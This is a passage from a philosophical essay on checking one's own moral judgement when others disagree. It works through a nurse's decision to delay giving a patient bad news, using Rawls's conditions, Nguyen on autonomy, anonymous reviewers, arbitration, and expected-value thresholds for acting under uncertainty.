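Even a competent judge sometimes judges badly, so he added conditions for a *considered judgement*. The judge must not expect to gain or suffer from her verdict. The conflict of interests must be real. She must have looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to put their side. She must feel certain, and competent people must have judged similar cases the same way at other times. She must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles.

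The nurse can't satisfy the last condition, because R is about applying two rules. Rawls needed that condition to avoid testing principles against judgements that people had derived from those same principles. Someone checking how rules were applied can drop it and keep the others. The nurse then finds that she has a stake in the verdict and hasn't heard from the patient. This makes her approval weaker evidence than it would be if she had judged a stranger's act after hearing from everyone, though it doesn't show that R is false.

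A corrupted agent can check some of these conditions, such as whether she stands to gain and whether she has spoken to the patient, because they are questions of fact. But she has to use her own judgement to decide whether she is sympathetic and open-minded, so she will probably conclude that she is. Feeling certain is no evidence here, because she would feel certain whether or not she was corrupted.

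### What other people can check

Before the nurse asks whose judgement to trust, she should find out what the disagreement is about. She can ask each colleague to suppose that she is right on one point and see whether their verdict changes. She could first ask, "If he had understood that there was bad news coming, would you still object?" A colleague who says no disagrees with her about a fact. If the colleague says yes, she can ask whether they would still object if the answer didn't count as deception, to find out whether they disagree about how to classify the act. She can then ask whether any amount of fear would have made the answer acceptable, to find out whether they disagree about how to weigh the rules.

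Tracing the dispute shows where at least one side has gone wrong, but not which side it is. It works well on facts, even for a corrupted agent, since her manager's training didn't damage her ability to ask a patient what he understood. On the other points, she still has to judge her colleague's answer using the idea of deception that he says is faulty. The check also can't reveal a mistake that all of them share, because nobody will dispute it.

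Some philosophers think that nobody should change a moral belief merely because other people disagree. Robert Paul Wolff held that a responsible person may learn about her obligations by following other people's arguments, as mathematicians do with each other, but not by taking their word, as people do when an explorer reports on places they can't see. Nguyen (2010), in *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, accepts Wolff's requirement for the sake of argument and tries to show that the nurse may still use her colleagues' dissent.

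Nguyen begins by distinguishing obedience from guidance. A soldier who carries out orders without asking whether they are right has handed over his judgement. A driver who follows a friend's car through a strange town keeps his, even if he doesn't know the reason for any of the turns. If the friend runs a red light, the driver has to decide whether to run it too, and he can't excuse himself by saying he was only following.

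Likewise, the nurse would be obeying a colleague if she adopted his verdict because it was his, but not if his dissent only made her less sure of her own reasoning. Nguyen compares this with homework that each student must do alone. A student breaks the rule by copying her partner's answers, but not by comparing answers and rechecking the ones that differ. On this account, the nurse gets no new moral belief from her colleague, only evidence about how well her mind is working. Learning that she was under the influence of a drug would give her the same kind of evidence, and nobody thinks her autonomy obliges her to ignore that.

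The evidence may not be as free of morality as Nguyen claims. The colleague's disagreement is a psychological fact, but it shows something about the nurse's reliability only if he is a good judge of right and wrong, and she can't decide whether he is without some view about which of his past verdicts were right. Nguyen admits that the line between moral and non-moral matters is hard to draw in places. The argument still works if the nurse may rely on moral judgements that nobody disputes, as Independence allows. It helps a corrupted agent less, because she may refuse to count as reliable anyone who wouldn't have approved of her.

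Nguyen goes further and argues that people may have a duty to look for disagreement. Philip Nickel had defended a duty to understand one's moral beliefs, partly because someone who acts on advice she doesn't understand can't tell whether it still applies when circumstances change. If a colleague tells the nurse to give the patient his result, and she then finds him with a visitor he barely knows, she needs to understand the advice to know what to do. Nickel allows exceptions for blind spots, as in Karen Jones's case of a man who knows he misses some of the difficulties women face at work and defers to somebody who notices them. Nguyen replies that if we should seek understanding because it helps us get things right, we should seek out critics for the same reason. The nurse probably has a blind spot about her own conduct, so she has more reason than usual to do this.

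### Sending the case out without names

The three colleagues know her, and they have talked to each other. She can avoid both problems by writing the case down without names and sending it to people who work somewhere else. Each of them should answer before hearing what the others think.

Her description of the case could sway the reviewers. She could describe the same patient as "a terrified man with nobody to comfort him" or as "a man who asked a direct question". She and a colleague should agree on the wording, and include several other cases so that the reviewers can't tell which one matters. They could also send some reviewers a version in which the nurse told the patient everything and a colleague called it cruel. If reviewers condemn the nurse in both versions, they may be hard on anyone whose conduct somebody has questioned.

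This is the best check on favouritism, and it also works against corruption if the reviewers learned their standards elsewhere. The reviewers can't consider what the description leaves out, such as the look on the patient's face. If they share a mistake, they will all repeat it, as Condorcet's theorem would lead us to expect if they trained under the same tutor.

The result also depends on who picks the reviewers. Suppose each possible reviewer approves of 70 per cent of right acts and 30 per cent of wrong ones, independently of the others. One reviewer's approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. Now suppose the nurse asks up to five people, stops when one approves, and tells the ward only about that one. The chance that at least one of the five approves is 99.8 per cent if R is true and 83 per cent if R is false. The approval she reports therefore has a likelihood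 ratio of only about 1.2, which makes it very weak evidence for R, even though she chose good judges and quoted one of them accurately.

The nurse could preserve most of the value of asking reviewers by reporting every answer, but that wouldn't help if she had picked people she expected to agree with her. It would be better to let a colleague choose the reviewers, or to draw names from a list that both of them accept, before anyone knows what the reviewers think. A nurse whose judgement is corrupted needs this most, because her choice of reviewers is likely to be distorted in the same direction.

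### Ending a dispute without settling it

If these checks fail, the four of them can ask someone to decide. In chapter 5 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes compares disputes in general to a disagreement over a financial account. He says an account isn't correct just because a great many people unanimously approve it, but two people who can't agree about one must choose an arbitrator and accept his decision, come to blows, or leave the matter undecided. He criticizes people who demand that "right reason" be the judge when they mean their own reason. He compares them to a card player who, after trumps have been settled, keeps treating his longest suit as trumps.

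An arbitrator's ruling ends the dispute because both sides agreed to accept it, whether or not he adds better than they do. If the senior nurse in charge of the hospital that night rules that the patient must hear his result, everyone knows what to do, but R may still be true. Her ruling is evidence about R only to the extent that she is a good judge of such cases. A nurse who thinks the ruling is mistaken may still follow it, unless it requires something so bad that she ought to refuse.

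This makes arbitration a poor way of finding errors but a fairly good protection against a corrupted agent. A sound arbitrator can stop the nurse from acting on a judgement that the manager distorted, even if she never suspects the distortion.

| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it misses | Does it work for a corrupted agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalising the principle | Making an exception for oneself | A principle drawn to fit the case | Rarely, because she accepts the false principle for everyone |
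| Reversing roles | Ignoring what the other person wants | A fanatic's ideal, or guessing the other person's wishes | Only if she finds out the wishes instead of imagining them |
| Imagining that someone else did it | Leniency towards oneself | False standards applied to everyone | No, if the standards themselves have changed |
| Asking what an enemy would allege | A weakness she half suspects | Faults she sees as virtues | Seldom |
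| Rawls's conditions | A personal stake, haste, a side not heard | A wrong verdict reached in good conditions | Partly, for the conditions that are plain matters of fact |
| Verdicts from before she had a stake | Bias and gradual change | Mistakes she made then as well | Yes, if the verdicts are older than the corruption |
| Tracing the dispute | False facts and talking at cross purposes | Mistakes that both sides share | Yes for facts, less for meanings and weights |
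| Unnamed case, separate reviewers | Favouritism and local habits | Omissions from the description, shared training | Yes, if she doesn't choose the reviewers |
| Arbitrator | None by itself | Any error the arbitrator makes | It can stop the act without correcting the belief |

### An evening of checking

Suppose it is eight o'clock, and the patient usually falls asleep at about eleven. The nurse is 40 per cent confident of R, which is between the 24 per cent she would reach if her three critics were independent and the 63 per cent she would reach if two of them had only repeated the first. The strengths of evidence below are invented.

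She starts with the principle that nurses may put off bad news until somebody can explain it, and finds that she would accept this principle from anyone. She would probably have accepted it whether or not R was true, so her confidence stays at 40 per cent. Then she puts herself in the patient's place. She would rather sleep, but she realises that she doesn't know what *he* would prefer, and it isn't in his notes. This doesn't change her confidence either, but it gives her something to find out.

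Next she imagines a nurse she dislikes giving the same answer, and realises she would have called it evasive. If that reaction is one and a half times as likely when R is false as when it is true, her confidence in R should fall to 31 per cent. That ratio may be too high, since she had already heard three people call her own answer deceptive, which may have influenced her reaction. When she considers what an enemy would say, she remembers that twice this month she found a reason to be elsewhere when a family was about to get bad news. That is mostly a reason to discount her own approval.

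In a notebook from before the manager arrived, she finds a remark that another nurse should have told a patient his result was back. That case resembles tonight's only loosely, because it happened at midday with a doctor in the next room. If she counts it as 1.2 to 1 against R, she is at 27 per cent. She then checks Rawls's conditions and sees that nobody has heard from the patient, who has the most at stake. She can't get rid of her own stake, but she could talk to the patient.

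When she looks for the source of the dispute, two colleagues admit that they would drop their objection if the patient had understood that there was news. The third would not, because he thinks nurses should never answer that way. Her confidence doesn't change, but she now knows that two of the three objections depend on what the patient understood, which she could ask about.

Finally, a colleague telephones three night nurses at another hospital and reads them the agreed description. Each answers separately, and two approve while one doesn't. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, the disapproval cancels one approval and the other approval multiplies the odds by 7/3, which brings her to 46 per cent.

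After two hours she is only slightly more confident. It is ten o'clock, and she has to decide what to do.

### How confident is confident enough?

How sure someone needs to be that an act is right depends partly on the act. Nguyen observes that most people think someone must be very sure before doing something drastic and irrevocable, such as killing a person, and adds that no one had yet given a good account of how certainty relates to justified action. The theory of expected value provides a simple account of that relation.

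Suppose an act gains 10 if it is right and costs 40 if it is wrong, while refraining scores 0 in either case. For someone whose confidence that the act is right is *p*, the expected value of acting is

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40

This is above 0 only if *p* is more than 0.8, so she needs more than 80 per cent confidence. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent.

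The calculation assumes that moral gains and losses can be measured on one scale. The ward's rules include no rate for weighing fear against deception, and some philosophers deny that any such rate exists. Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, though, and a rough ratio is often enough. If the loss from being wrong is between two and six times the gain from being right, the threshold for acting lies between 67 and 86 per cent confidence. A person can then act at 90 per cent confidence but not at 50. Between 67 and 86 per cent, a person who can't compare the stakes more precisely can't use the formula to decide.

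High stakes may affect what a person should believe as well as what she should do. A nurse who remembers that a patient has no allergies might bring him breakfast without checking, but she would look at his chart before giving him penicillin. On a view called *pragmatic encroachment*, the danger raises the standard her belief has to meet, so she may no longer be entitled to the belief she held at breakfast. Cullity (2021), in *Moral Disagreement, Self-Trust, and Complacency*, argues from three principles for provisional trust in one's own moral judgement, and holds that the same principles reveal a distinctive form of encroachment on moral beliefs. If self-trust is provisional, the nurse may start from her own moral judgement without treating it as final, and disagreement from others can sometimes mean that she ought to suspend it.

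It is controversial whether stakes change the standards for belief, since the evidence in the chart is the same whatever the nurse is about to do. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, also let practical matters shift a kind of threshold for belief, though in a different way from encroachment. Robert Pasnau argues that trusting oneself has a value of its own that bears on what one ought, all things considered, to believe in a disagreement. That might be a reason for the nurse to keep believing R, but it would be a poor reason for keeping the patient uninformed, because he gains nothing from her self-trust if R is false.

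### When refraining may be wrong too

Kant would have forbidden the nurse to do anything that might be wrong, which left her no option at all. The more careful principle of Moral Caution in *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* (Matheson 2021) avoids this. It says that a person should not do something if she knows that not doing it isn't wrong, and she ought either to believe that doing it is seriously wrong or to suspend judgement about whether it is. For example, someone who can't decide whether eating meat is seriously wrong, but knows that eating beans isn't wrong, should eat the beans.

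The second condition has the same effect as scoring refraining at 0. Neither telling the patient nor waiting meets it, because each may break a rule. The nurse therefore can't use Moral Caution to choose between them, and the 80 per cent threshold doesn't apply either. She has to compare how bad each option would be if it were the wrong one.

As a third option, she could tell the patient that a result has come back, that a doctor can explain it in the morning, and that she will phone the doctor on call if he wants to talk tonight. This would frighten him somewhat, and he would still have to wait for a full explanation. But he would no longer think there was no news, and he could say what he wanted. The table gives some invented scores.

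| What she does | If waiting is right | If waiting is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing until morning | 0 | −30 |
| Tells him the result tonight | −30 | 0 |
| Tells him there is a result and offers to ring the doctor | −8 | −8 |

At 46 per cent confidence, the expected score is −16.2 for waiting and −13.8 for telling him, so the offer is clearly best. On these figures, it remains best while her confidence is between about 27 and 73 per cent. It does well because it is never very bad, although anyone who knew whether R was true would choose something else.

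The scores are also open to dispute. A nurse who dreads frightening people might score telling him at −60 when waiting is right, and waiting at only −10 when it is wrong. At 46 per cent she would then wait. She could accept her critics' estimate of how likely she is to be wrong and still do what she wanted, by deciding that her mistake would be minor. If the manager distorted how she weighs fear against honesty, the scores are distorted too. She should therefore ask her reviewers how bad each mistake would be, as well as which one they think she is making.

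### Delay, refusal and taking over

It often makes sense to put off a decision and learn more. Suppose the nurse is at 50 per cent, and one more telephone call would take her to either 80 or 20. With the scores in the table, she would then either wait or tell him, with an expected score of −6 in both cases instead of −8. The call is worth making if the delay itself lowers the expected score by less than 2. That is probably true at nine o'clock, but at five to eleven the delay may take away the patient's only chance to decide anything before he falls asleep.

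The nurse's dispute is about whether to wait, so delaying favours one side, which it would not do for someone wondering whether to report a theft next month. If the nurse gives herself another half hour eight times, she will have waited most of the night without ever deciding to. She can prevent this by setting a time at which she will act on whatever she then believes.

Other things being equal, she should also prefer acts that she can undo. She can't take back the result once the patient has heard it, but if she waits, she can still tell him any time before he falls asleep. That is a reason to wait while she is finding something out, but it weakens as the evening goes on, because he can't get the evening back either. If she makes the offer, he can still choose to hear more or to wait.

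Nguyen thinks disagreement should lead to self-doubt, and self-doubt to restraint in action. Restraint matters most when other people are ready to act on their own judgement. Suppose the nurse still favours waiting and a colleague is on his way to tell the patient. She could refuse to go with him, or she could stop him, perhaps by hiding the chart. If she refuses, he will probably go in anyway, so refusing may do only 2 units of good if she is right and only 1 unit of harm if she is wrong. She would need to be more than 33 per cent confident that she is right. If stopping him does 10 units of good when she is right and 40 units of harm when she is wrong, she needs to be more than 80 per cent confident.

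Stopping him also removes a check. If she only refuses, someone who doesn't share her mistake can still correct it, but if she takes over, everything depends on her judgement. This is most dangerous if she is corrupted and doesn't know it. She should still intervene sometimes. If a colleague were about to inject a patient with ten times the correct dose, she should grab the syringe, because she could be almost certain of the facts and the rule against harm plainly covers them.

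But refusing can also determine what happens. If she is the only nurse on the ward and declines to tell the patient, he waits until morning, just as he would if she were certain of R.
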